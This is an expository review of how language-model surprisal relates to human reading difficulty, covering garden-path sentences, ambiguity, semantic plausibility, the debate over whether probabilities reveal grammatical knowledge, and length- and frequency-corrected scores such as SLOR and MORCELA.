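As with the literal and idiomatic uses of "kicked the bucket", a language model gives an ambiguous word form a single probability. If the model is accurate, that probability is the sum over every reading r that the form could have in the context c:

P(w | c) = Σ P(w, r | c)

Suppose that after "They walked to the", "bank" has a probability of 1/256 in its financial sense and 1/4,096 in its riverside sense. If the two senses were separate words, their surprisals would be 8 and 12 bits. As one word, "bank" has a surprisal of 7.9 bits, whichever sense the writer means. Sharing a form therefore lowers the surprisal of the riverside sense by about 4 bits but barely changes that of the financial sense.

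Roger Levy argued in 2008 that the probabilities of sentence structures add up in the same way. In Janet's sentence, "who decides" fits two structures and gets probability from both. If one noun is plural, as in "the executive of the assistants who decides", only one structure fits, so "decides" should be more surprising and people should read it more slowly. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues tested this in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (2024), with 2,000 people who pressed a key to reveal each new word. Readers slowed by about 27 ms when the clause had to describe the more distant noun, but showed no reliable slowdown when it had to describe the nearer one. Adding up probabilities predicts a slowdown in both cases. Readers may attach the clause to the nearer noun straight away, which would mean they don't add up the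 probabilities of different structures as fully as a model can.

### "The old man the boat", word by word

The sentence "The old man the boat" is grammatical and means that old people operate the boat. Most readers first take "the old man" as a phrase about one man and get stuck at the second "the".

John Hale's 2001 account of surprisal explains why. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, set out the derivation. The prefix probability of some words is the total probability of all sentence structures that begin with them. The surprisal of a word compares the prefix probabilities before and after it:

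S(wₜ) = −log₂ [prefix(w₁ … wₜ) / prefix(w₁ … wₜ₋₁)]

A new word can only eliminate structures, so a word that eliminates half of the remaining probability has a surprisal of 1 bit. Levy showed that a word's surprisal equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of the structures after and before the word, a standard measure of how far a distribution has moved. The proof is short if each structure includes its words. The probability of a surviving structure τ changes from P(τ)/prefix(w₁ … wₜ₋₁) to P(τ)/prefix(w₁ … wₜ), so the ratio of new to old is the same for every survivor. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, which is the surprisal.

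The table shows this applied to the words after "The old", with invented probabilities. The noun reading is still possible after the second "the" because the sentence could continue as "The old man the boat rescued was grateful".

| Word | Probability if "man" is a noun | Probability if "man" is a verb | Noun reading's share afterwards | Surprisal (bits) | Surprisal with only the verb reading (bits) |
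|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1/16 | 1/4,096 | 99.6% | 4.0 | 12 |
| the | 1/4,096 | 1/4 | 20% | 9.7 | 2 |
| boat | 1/1,024 | 1/64 | 1.5% | 6.3 | 6 |
| . | 0 | 1/4 | 0% | 2.0 | 2 |

"Man" has low surprisal because the noun reading supplies nearly all of its probability. The next word, "the", is one of the most common in English, but here it has 7.7 bits more surprisal than it would if the verb reading were the only one. An agreement error added only 5 bits in the invented sentences about cats. Anyone who searched for errors by looking for peaks in surprisal would flag this sentence, although it is grammatical.

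Both surprisal columns add up to 22 bits. The full stop eliminates the noun reading and leaves only the verb reading's probability, so the temporary ambiguity moves surprisal from "man" to later words without changing the total. It can therefore distort a comparison at a single word much more than a comparison of whole sentences. An ambiguity that lasts to the end of the sentence, as in Janet's, lowers the total because both readings add to the sentence's probability.

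### How much garden-path sentences slow people down

Psycholinguists call these garden-path sentences, because the first words lead the reader towards a structure that turns out to be wrong. Most of the recent evidence concerns three types. The table gives Huang and colleagues' examples and their estimates of how much longer people spent on the word after "remained" than in an unambiguous version.

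| Ambiguity | Garden-path sentence | Unambiguous version | Slowdown (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative clause | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl who was fed the lamb remained … | 202 |
| Verb with or without an object | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained … | 150 |
| Object or clause | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl found that the lamb remained … | 64 |

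If reading effort depends only on surprisal, each extra bit should add the same amount of time in a garden-path sentence as in any other. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) tested this on the same three types of garden-path sentence in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*. They calculated surprisal with LSTM models, estimated the time per bit from ordinary sentences the same people had read, and used that rate to predict the slowdown in garden-path sentences. Earlier work had found about 4 ms per bit. At that rate, a 70 ms slowdown requires 17.5 extra bits, so the word must be about 185,000 times less probable than in the unambiguous version.

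Surprisal correctly predicted a slowdown in all three types, but the predicted slowdown was much too small. It also predicted more difficulty for the "found" type than for the "attacked" type, but readers had more difficulty with the "attacked" type. The reading data came from 224 people for those two types and 73 others for the reduced relatives, too few to rank all three reliably.

Huang and colleagues' benchmark removed that weakness. Every participant read all three types, mixed with ordinary sentences, and between 220 and 440 people read each item. For reduced relatives, GPT-2's surprisal predicted a slowdown of about 7 ms, but the observed slowdown was 202 ms. An LSTM did no better, and neither model ranked the three types correctly. People also often misunderstood the sentences. For reduced relatives, only 44% of answers to comprehension questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?"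 were correct.

The benchmark also included agreement errors, such as "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately". These slowed readers by 57 ms, while the grammatical reduced relatives slowed them about 3.5 times as much. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may attribute an agreement error to a typo or their own faulty memory and move on. The models underestimated the agreement effect by a factor of about seven, which implies that they predicted around 8 ms, close to the 7 ms for reduced relatives. On this evidence, neither reading times nor surprisal reliably distinguishes a grammatical sentence that is hard to analyse from an ungrammatical one.

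### Separating structure from words

One possible reason for the small predictions is that a language model gives too little weight to sentence structure. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen tested this in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) by calculating surprisal over grammatical categories instead of words. They used supertags, which are about the most detailed categories available and encode how a word combines with its neighbours. "Gathered" has one supertag in "The squirrels gathered near the tree" and another in "The squirrels gathered a few acorns", where it takes an object.

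A word's supertag often remains uncertain after one has read the word, so the measure averages over the possibilities c:

syntactic surprisal = −log₂ Σ P(c | words up to and including w) · P(c | words before w)

Arehalli and colleagues trained four LSTMs to predict both words and supertags. A rare noun such as "microbes" had high ordinary surprisal but low syntactic surprisal, because a noun was expected in that context. Across the ordinary sentences, syntactic surprisal had no significant correlation with word frequency (r = −0.021). It therefore removes one of the main confounds of ordinary surprisal, but it does not isolate grammaticality. For example, "trying" in "girls trying to save up" has high syntactic surprisal because the structure is uncommon, even though the phrase is grammatical.

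At the word that resolved the ambiguity, syntactic surprisal predicted slowdowns 1.5 to 2.9 ms larger than ordinary surprisal did. Combining the two measures raised the predicted slowdowns slightly more, but they were still about ten times too small.

Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, criticise this formula because it can assign a cost to a word that changes nothing. If two supertags are equally likely both before and after the word, the result is 1 bit. The formula also ignores earlier words, although the difficulty in "The old man the boat" comes from having to reclassify "man". They start instead from a way of splitting surprisal in two:

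surprisal = change in the probabilities of the structures + expected surprisal of the word given the updated probabilities

At "the" in the worked example, the noun reading's share falls from 99.6% to 20%, a change of 5.7 bits. The other term is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 bits, and together they make the 9.7 bits in the table. Zhou and colleagues keep only the change in structure, and measure it with a family of divergences that has an adjustable parameter α:

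D(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) · log₂ Σ p(x) · (p(x)/q(x))^(α − 1)

Here q is the distribution over structures before the word and p is the distribution after it. As α approaches 1, this becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Larger values of α give more weight to the most probable structures. With α = 2, the change at "the" is 7.4 bits.

To apply this to real sentences, they trained a parser that assigns probabilities to whole grammatical trees while the later words are still hidden. On Huang and colleagues' data, their measure was the only one tested that ranked the three types in the human order. Higher values of α brought the predicted slowdowns closer to the observed ones, but all of them were still too small. Within a single type, the measure was no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences people would find hardest. The result supports the idea that revising a structure adds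 its own difficulty, but it leaves much of the difference between sentences unexplained.

### Fewer readings, or a retrained model

People may consider fewer structures at once than a language model does. A reader who has dropped the correct structure should find the next word much less predictable. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this with models that predict words and build explicit sentence structures, called parses. The probability of the next word is a weighted average over the parses s of the preceding words:

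P(next word | words) = Σ P(next word | s, words) · P(s | words)

Timkey and colleagues kept only the k most probable parses and varied k from 1 to 1,000. The predicted garden-path effects were largest when k was roughly 2 to 10. They were smallest at k = 1, apparently because a single parse was often so poor that the next word was surprising even in the unambiguous sentences. In an extreme condition, they removed every parse with the correct reading, so the next word was ungrammatical under all the remaining parses, but the predicted slowdown was still far too small.

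In the worked example, removing the verb reading raises the surprisal of "the" from 9.7 to 12 bits. At about 2 ms per bit, the rate for GPT-2 in Huang and colleagues' data, that predicts a slowdown of less than 5 ms. A slowdown of 200 ms would need about 100 bits, a probability of roughly 1 in 10³⁰. Training on ordinary text seldom leads a model to assign such a low probability to a common word, even one that doesn't fit the grammar of the sentence so far. Keeping few parses also made the models worse at predicting reading times for ordinary sentences.

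Yoshida and colleagues instead asked whether any neural language model could produce the right surprisals. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on Huang and colleagues' sentences until each model's surprisals matched people's reading times. A penalty kept the reading time per bit of surprisal close to its original value, so that a model could not lower surprisal elsewhere and increase the time per bit to compensate. They then tested the models on sentences whose ambiguous verbs and critical words had not appeared in the training set.

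| Ambiguity | Share of human slowdown predicted by GPT-2 small before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative clause | 7% | 73% |
| Object or clause | 19% | 83% |
| Verb with or without an object | 15% | 73% |

The retrained models also ranked the three types correctly and better predicted reading times in three collections of ordinary text. Training on one type improved predictions for the others. For example, after training on reduced relatives alone, GPT-2 small predicted a slowdown of 51.5 ms for the "found" type, up from 9.6 ms.

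This shows that the failure of standard models doesn't rule out an explanation based on surprisal. It is much weaker evidence that the explanation is correct, because the researchers fitted the probabilities to the reading times they were meant to explain. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge the problem, asking what evidence could refute surprisal theory if researchers may train a model in any way they like. The method does have limits, since it reproduced at most 22% of the extra difficulty of clauses like "the reporter that the senator attacked", a difficulty that many researchers attribute to memory.

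The retraining raised GPT-2 small's average surprisal on one collection of stories by about 0.6 bits per token, and greatly increased its surprisal at the critical words of grammatical garden-path sentences. Yet its accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs fell only from 82% to 80%. A model's surprisal at difficult grammatical sentences can therefore change a great deal with little change in its ability to choose the grammatical sentence in a pair.

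Eye movements suggest that the reading difficulty surprisal misses may come from repairing misreadings. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded 368 people reading many of the same sentences and compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. Surprisal largely accounted for the extra time people spent on a critical word when their eyes then moved forward, but not for how often they went back or how long they spent rereading. The key-press method combines these stages, so the retrained GPT-2 models may have learned word probabilities that also reflect the time spent repairing misreadings.

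### Ambiguity and word frequency

Context usually settles the meaning of ambiguous words, which would otherwise seriously hinder communication. In *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context*, Pimentel, Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2020) proposed that the more ambiguous a word is, the more its contexts should reveal about it. They measured ambiguity as the entropy of a word's meanings, estimated in one version as the logarithm of the number of senses listed in the dictionary database WordNet, and in another from how widely BERT's internal representations of the word vary. They also estimated each word's average surprisal given the words on both sides of it.

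When ambiguity was estimated with BERT, more ambiguous words had lower average surprisal in all 18 languages tested, with correlations from −0.31 in Portuguese to −0.55 in Yoruba. With WordNet, the correlations were much weaker, between −0.07 and −0.14 in five languages and absent in Finnish. Part of the difference may arise because BERT also supplied the surprisal estimates in the first test.

Word frequency complicates both results. The hypothesis concerns PMI, but a common word can have low average surprisal even in uninformative contexts, because its frequency term is small. Common words also tend to have more senses, and Pimentel and colleagues found that frequency helped to predict their BERT measure even after controlling for the number of senses in WordNet. The simple correlations between ambiguity and surprisal may therefore arise partly because ambiguous words tend to be common.

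The senses of a single word differ in frequency too. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) studied "may" and "must". "Alex must be at school" can express an obligation or a conclusion about where Alex is. In general English text, about 83% of uses of "may" express possibility rather than permission, and about 84% of uses of "must" express obligation rather than a conclusion. The researchers placed identical sentences after contexts that favoured one sense or the other, and 25 adults confirmed the intended meanings. Of the seven models tested, the three larger ones, with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters, tended to give each word lower surprisal in its more common sense. The four much smaller models showed no clear difference.

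This fits the idea that a word's surprisal depends on how common the intended sense is, even when its form and the sentence stay the same. The evidence is indirect, because Başar and colleagues inferred sense frequencies from published corpus studies instead of counting them in the models' training text. The contexts also differed in wording, which could affect surprisal.

Ambiguity also affects frequency counts, because the frequency of a form is the sum of the frequencies of its senses. A form with four equally common senses has a frequency term 2 bits lower than each sense would have as a separate word. The noun accounts for nearly all occurrences of "man", so subtracting the word's frequency term from its surprisal corrects for the common noun, even in "The old man the boat", where "man" is a rare verb.

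## Implausible sentences, and whether ungrammaticality has a surprisal signature of its own

A sentence can be grammatical, use common and unambiguous words, and still have high surprisal because its meaning is implausible. "The laptop bought the teacher" contains the same words as "The teacher bought the laptop", so word frequency does not distinguish them, but its meaning is far less probable. If nonsense raises surprisal as much as a grammatical error does, surprisal alone cannot show which of the two a sentence contains.

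### Impossible and unlikely events

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested models on pairs like the one about the laptop and found that they tended to assign the possible event a higher probability than the impossible one. The models were less consistent on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where both events are possible but one is less usual. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) covers 391 such pairs and 395 others in which only the object changes, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The conclusion in its title applies both to models trained only to predict text and to models trained further to follow instructions.

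A model can handle the laptop pair just by learning that laptops seldom buy anything. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) uses pairs in which both participants are people. It compares the surprisal of "served" in "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress served" with its surprisal in "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer served". Across seven models from the GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa families, swapping the two nouns had a weak effect, and it had no effect in the smallest GPT-2. Replacing a noun had a larger effect, as when "which illustrator the author had hired" became "which readers the author had hired". Surprisal therefore depended more on which words occurred together than on who did what to whom.

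Related words can even make an impossible event less surprising than a possible one. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 models on sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …". Models easily ranked "doctor" above "stamp". The hard comparison was between "guest", which is possible but has little to do with cures, and "medication", which is related but impossible. On pairs like this, every model scored at or below chance (50%) in both English and Mandarin. Larger models did no better, and accuracy in the Pythia family never rose above chance during training. The test used only 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones, and covered only one type of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living one can.

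Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) found a more orderly result in *Shades of Zero*. They wrote 70 phrase beginnings, such as "chilling a drink using", and gave each one five types of ending. One group of people sorted the first four types into categories, and another rated how likely the events were from 0 to 100.

| Type of ending | Example | Labels that matched the researchers' (%) | Mean likelihood rating |
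|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96 | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55 | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63 | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83 | 4.2 |
| Ungrammatical | onto | not tested | not tested |

In each of the five neural models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-70B, average surprisal rose from each row of the table to the next. The frequency of the endings cannot explain the rise, because the inconceivable and ungrammatical ones were the most common in a large corpus. A model that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four event types. Michaelov and colleagues set relatedness against possibility and Hu, Sosa and Ullman did not, so both results can be right. On average, surprisal rises as plausibility falls, but it can be a very poor guide to plausibility on pairs chosen to make it fail.

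People rated impossible and inconceivable events as equally unlikely, although they usually put them in different categories. The models' surprisals for these events, by contrast, varied widely. People thus judge how likely an event is separately from what is wrong with it, while a single probability combines the two.

Two later studies suggest that surprisal also doesn't fully reflect what a model has learned about events. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, subtracted a model's internal representation of one sentence in a pair from that of the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the resulting direction classified new pairs at least as well as sentence probability did. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) deals with Turkish sentences in which a relative clause could describe either of two nouns.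 Native speakers chose one reading 38.9 percentage points more often when world knowledge favoured it. The log probabilities of three language models shifted less, and one model's shifted the wrong way.

### Five versions of one sentence

Researchers have thus used the same probabilities as evidence of what models have learned about both events and grammar. Leivada and colleagues asked whether grammatical errors affect surprisal in a way that nothing else does. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences and four altered versions of each.

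| Version | Example ending of "John was craving a glass of …" | Predicted rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Control | cold water | none |
| Less frequent phrase | cold beer | smallest |
| Pragmatically odd | cold tears | second smallest |
| Semantically odd | cold laptops | second largest |
| Ungrammatical | water cold | largest |

The two kinds of oddness differ in that tears can at least be drunk, while laptops cannot. The researchers predicted the largest rise for the ungrammatical version because it breaks the sentence's structure, whereas a reader can still work out what a glass of cold laptops would be.

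They used eight models with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters to calculate the total surprisal of every sentence, and subtracted the surprisal of the control. A regression then estimated the effect of each version, adjusting for the frequency and length of the nouns. The table gives these estimates, which are in bits according to the paper's definition of surprisal.

| Model | Less frequent phrase, compared with control | Pragmatically odd, compared with ungrammatical | Semantically odd, compared with ungrammatical |
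|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.01 | 0.54 | 3.72 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.10 | 0.59 | 3.65 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.00 | −0.19 | 3.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 0.94 | 3.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.01 | 0.02 | 2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.97 | 1.27 | 3.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.96 | 3.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.84 | 2.25 | 4.75 |

The less frequent phrases did not differ significantly from the controls in any model. Ungrammatical, semantically odd and pragmatically odd sentences all raised surprisal, by at least 7.9 bits more than the less frequent phrases did. Semantically odd sentences had significantly higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones in all eight models. Pragmatically odd sentences were about level with ungrammatical ones in seven models and significantly higher in the DeepSeek model. The ranges for individual sentences also overlapped heavily.

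This ranking is the reverse of the one Hu, Sosa and Ullman found, in which ungrammatical endings had the highest surprisal. The two studies used different kinds of errors. "Chilling a drink using onto" puts a preposition where a noun belongs, while "a glass of water cold" keeps two closely associated words but reverses their order. The studies also scored sentences differently, since Hu, Sosa and Ullman averaged surprisal over the tokens of the ending. Whether an error is more surprising than nonsense evidently depends on which examples of each a researcher picks. That variability supports the main claim of Leivada and colleagues but undermines their ranking.

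### Problems with the design

The less frequent phrases are a poor test of frequency. Changing "water" to "beer" alters the frequency of the noun, the frequency of the phrase and the meaning of the sentence, and these changes can offset one another. "Cold beer" may be rarer than "cold water" in general, but it is a natural thing to crave a glass of. Leivada and colleagues conclude from the near-zero estimates that simple differences in noun frequency do not significantly affect surprisal, but their regression already controlled for noun frequency, so the first column of the table shows only the effect that remains. The separate estimates for frequency were not significant either, but 50 sentences are too few to detect small effects. The 95% confidence interval for Gemma-2B in the first column runs from −1.3 to 1.3 bits, and halving a noun's frequency adds only 1 bit to its frequency term.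 With far more sentences, White and Arase found a large effect of frequency.

The odd versions also differ from the control in more ways than the ungrammatical version does. "Water cold" has the same words as "cold water", so the frequency terms cancel and both words still suit a glass. "Cold laptops" replaces "water" with a noun unrelated to glasses, and the experiments with waitresses and medication showed that such a change strongly affects surprisal, whether or not the result is possible. Adjusting for noun frequency does not remove this effect. Adjusting for length may not work fully either, because the researchers counted syllables and the models process tokens.

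Leivada and colleagues use one kind of error, putting the adjective after the noun, to represent ungrammaticality in general. They acknowledge this, and also that a multilingual model may have learned that order from Spanish and other Romance languages, which regularly use it. A pattern that is normal in Spanish is an odd example of "impossible language", the phrase in the paper's title. English also allows "He drank the water cold", so some of the reversed sentences may be less clearly wrong than the researchers intended.

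It is also unclear whether "cold laptops" makes its sentence ungrammatical. Some verbs and nouns have to be combined with a certain kind of word, as "a glass of" has to be followed by something drinkable. Linguists call this a selectional restriction, and they have long disagreed about whether breaking one is an error of syntax or only of meaning. If it is an error of syntax, the semantically odd sentences are ungrammatical too, and the experiment compares two kinds of ungrammaticality.

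Leivada and colleagues also use "cold tears" to argue against the view, held by some researchers, that language models have mastered the forms of language but lack knowledge of the world and of social use. If that view is right, they argue, a sentence whose only fault is pragmatic should not raise surprisal. This argument is weak because "cold tears" is an unusual phrase after "a glass of", and a model needs only the statistics of words to give it a low probability.

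These flaws affect estimates of how much more surprising nonsense is than an error. They do much less to defend the idea that ungrammaticality has a unique surprisal signature, because one kind of grammatical sentence with equally high surprisal is enough to refute it. "Powerful tea" and "The old man the boat" were already evidence against it.

### From the missing signature to grammatical knowledge

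Leivada and colleagues go further than saying that high surprisal has many causes. Their argument has five steps:

1. If probability is a proxy for grammaticality, an error must affect surprisal in a way that no other oddity does.
2. Semantic and pragmatic oddness raise surprisal as much as an error, or more.
3. So nobody can infer from a rise in surprisal that a sentence is ungrammatical.
4. In earlier experiments, rises in surprisal coincided with errors because the researchers included no other kind of oddity.
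5. So those experiments do not show that the models have learned the rules of syntax.

The diner's grimace illustrates the first three steps, since it would reveal too much salt only if the diner grimaced at nothing else. Similarly, if a researcher knows which of two people has post-traumatic stress disorder and finds that this person reports lower life satisfaction, the researcher has found a link but cannot diagnose a stranger from a low score on the same questionnaire.

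Hu and colleagues never claimed that surprisal can diagnose a single sentence, and under their message model the semantically odd sentence could easily be the more surprising one. Suppose that a slip adds 10 bits, the figure invented earlier, and that people write about a glass of cold water 16,000 times as often as about a glass of cold laptops. The rare message then adds about 14 bits, 4 more than the error in "water cold". If the ratio were only 100 to 1, the rare message would add less than 7 bits and the error would be more surprising. Because the model is compatible with either ranking, the five-way comparison neither refutes it nor gives it much support.

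Hu and colleagues would deny the step from 4 to 5, because an experiment isolates one cause by holding the others constant. "Cold water" and "water cold" share a message but differ in order, so a consistent difference in surprisal within such pairs shows that the model responds to order, even though surprisal alone doesn't reveal whether a sentence is grammatical. The pairs with tears and laptops have different messages, so they aren't suitable for measuring grammar.

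Leivada and colleagues suggest that the models assign high surprisal to ungrammatical sentences because the patterns were absent from their training data, rather than because the models have learned a grammatical rule. This is hard to rule out for their own ungrammatical sentences, since "cold water" is a common sequence and "water cold" is not. It is a weaker explanation for the agreement results from Gulordava and colleagues' nonsense sentences, where the correct and incorrect versions were both unfamiliar and the models still usually assigned lower surprisal to the correct one. Matched pairs are therefore better evidence of grammatical knowledge when neither sentence is familiar.

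The first step is also ambiguous, because the two sides use "proxy" differently. If a proxy must classify any sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical, then errors need a surprisal signature of their own, and surprisal fails. If it only has to reveal the effect of an error under controlled conditions, no unique signature is necessary. Leivada and colleagues' conclusion about syntactic knowledge requires the second reading to be false, but their experiment bears only on the first. Even if errors have no signature in surprisal, they might have one inside the model. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) looks for one by separating grammaticality from string probability in a model's internal states.

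### Whether models should judge sentences one at a time

The critics' other objection is to how the models were tested, and it doesn't depend on comparing nonsense with errors. Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada reported in 2023 that three models performed almost at chance when asked whether sentences were grammatical. Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald and others replied in 2024 that the same models did very well when scored on the probabilities they gave to the sentences in matched pairs. Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected in *Reply to Hu et al.* (2024) that this task was easier than the original, because people had judged single sentences while the models only had to rank two. Fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the old one.

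They then looked for the total surprisal threshold that best separated the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. Even with that threshold, accuracy was only 60% for one GPT-3 model and 58% for another, about the same as the 59% and 56% the models scored when asked directly. This low accuracy fits what Hu and colleagues later predicted for unpaired sentences.

The stronger part of the objection is that a speaker who hears "The cats annoys Tim" notices the mistake without hearing the correct version, and that a rare word such as "ocelots" doesn't make a correct sentence sound wrong. Leivada, Günther and Dentella hold that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, and that comparing it with a second sentence can't settle which. In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir made the related charge, quoted by Hu and colleagues, that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely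 foreign" to language models. Katzir and Danny Fox have since allowed that the two may sometimes be aligned closely enough for probability to be informative about grammaticality.

Hu and colleagues argue that a fair comparison need not give people and models the same test. They borrow Andrew Lampinen's example that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. A test should suit the abilities of whoever takes it, and language models are trained to predict text, not to judge sentences. This is a good reason not to infer ignorance when a model fails the human test, but it doesn't justify crediting the model with the ability that test measures.

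Researchers also need matched comparisons when they measure people's expectations instead of their judgments. Lee and colleagues took their sentences from studies of the N400, a brain response that reflects how strongly a person had predicted a word. Those studies compared responses to the same kind of word in matched contexts, because a single measurement reveals little about why a word was unexpected. The need for matched comparisons may therefore come from the measurement more than from the mind or model being studied. People differ from models in that they can also report a judgment, but the N400 does not show how they reach it.

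Language models write almost entirely grammatical text, even with no matched sentence for comparison. Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that the same models give such overlapping probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical strings, but their own framework explains much of this. If writers make an error in 1 message out of 100, all ungrammatical strings together receive no more than about 1% of the probability, so a model that has learned this will seldom produce one. The probabilities of individual strings can still overlap, because that 1% includes common slips.

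Critics can reply that fluent writing might come from imitating familiar forms. The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Hu and colleagues defend the claim that probabilities can reveal what a model has learned about grammatical structure, which matched pairs can support. Leivada, Günther and Dentella dispute the claim that models have human-like grammatical abilities, which include the ability to judge a single unfamiliar sentence. No score on matched pairs can establish that ability.

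## Scores that correct for frequency and length

Researchers have proposed several scores for judging a sentence without a matched partner. These scores correct the sentence's log probability for its length and the frequency of its words, both of which a program can measure without any knowledge of grammar or meaning.

### Dividing by length

Total surprisal can only grow as a sentence gets longer, even if the sentence stays just as acceptable. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, point out that joining two acceptable sentences with "and" often produces another acceptable sentence, but its probability may be only slightly higher than the product of the two original probabilities. In the invented example, "The cats annoy Tim" had 39 bits of surprisal and "The ocelots annoy Tim" had 47, so the joined sentence would have roughly 80.

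The simplest correction is the mean log probability. If p is a sentence's log probability and ℓ is its number of tokens,

mean log probability = p / ℓ

With mean surprisal, the joined sentence scores about the same as its parts. The mean also avoids the counting argument against thresholds on total surprisal, because infinitely many sentences can have a mean surprisal below a fixed threshold.

Dividing total surprisal by length can make short sentences look worse than long ones. Suppose every sentence has 8 bits of surprisal per token, plus a one-off 17 bits because its first words have little context to predict them. A sentence of 5 tokens then has 57 bits, or 11.4 per token, and one of 20 tokens has 177 bits, or 8.9 per token, although both are equally ordinary.

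The mean also depends on the tokeniser. If the tokeniser splits "ocelots" into three tokens with the same total surprisal, "The ocelots annoy Tim" has 7 tokens instead of 5, and its mean log probability rises from −9.4 to −6.7. It then scores higher than the sentence about cats (−7.8), only because "ocelots" is rare enough to be split.

### SLOR and MORCELA

The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) corrects for word frequency as well as length. It comes from Pauls and Klein (2012), in *Large-Scale Syntactic Language Modeling with Treelets*, who tested language models on telling grammatical English from automatically generated text. Let u be the sum of the log unigram probabilities of the sentence's tokens, which is the log probability the sentence would have if someone had drawn each token at random according to its frequency. Then

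SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

SLOR subtracts the whole of u for every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, propose a more flexible score called MORCELA:

MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

β sets how much of the frequency term to subtract, and γ is a constant added before dividing by length, so it affects short sentences most. MORCELA equals SLOR when β = 1 and γ = 0, and the mean log probability when both are 0. The researchers fit β and γ for each model with a linear regression that predicts human acceptability ratings from p/ℓ, u/ℓ and 1/ℓ. If the weights on these terms are a, b and c, then β = −b/a and γ = c/a.

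The next table adds invented frequency terms, with u = −57 bits for the cat sentence and −69 bits for the ocelot sentence.

| Token | Frequency term (bits) | Surprisal in context (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| cats / ocelots | 14 / 26 | 11 / 19 | 3 / 7 |
| annoy | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Tim | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| . | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 57 / 69 | 39 / 47 | 18 / 22 |

Tjuatja and colleagues estimated β at 0.645 and γ at 11.6 for Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, γ is about 16.8 bits. The table below uses these values and assumes that "annoys" is as common as "annoy".

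| Sentence | Grammatical? | Mean log probability | SLOR | MORCELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cats annoy Tim. | Yes | −7.8 | 3.6 | 2.91 |
| The ocelots annoy Tim. | Yes | −9.4 | 4.4 | 2.86 |
| The cats annoys Tim. | No | −8.8 | 2.6 | 1.91 |
| The ocelots annoys Tim. | No | −10.4 | 3.4 | 1.86 |

The mean log probability still places the ungrammatical sentence about cats above the grammatical one about ocelots. SLOR and MORCELA both rank the two grammatical sentences above the two ungrammatical ones. However, SLOR favours the rare word, because "ocelots" is 12 bits rarer than "cats" but only 8 bits more surprising in context. If "ocelots" were 2 bits rarer but no more surprising in context, SLOR would rank "The ocelots annoys Tim" above "The cats annoy Tim". MORCELA subtracts only 0.645 of the difference in frequency, or 7.7 bits, so it gives the two grammatical sentences nearly the same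 score.

### SLOR as an average of PMI

Hu and colleagues showed that SLOR equals the average PMI between each token and the words before it. Both p and u are sums over tokens, so they combine term by term:

SLOR = (1/ℓ) Σ [log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) − log P(wₙ)] = (1/ℓ) Σ PMI(wₙ; w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The last column of the token table therefore lists PMI values. Their averages, 18/5 = 3.6 and 22/5 = 4.4, are the SLOR scores.

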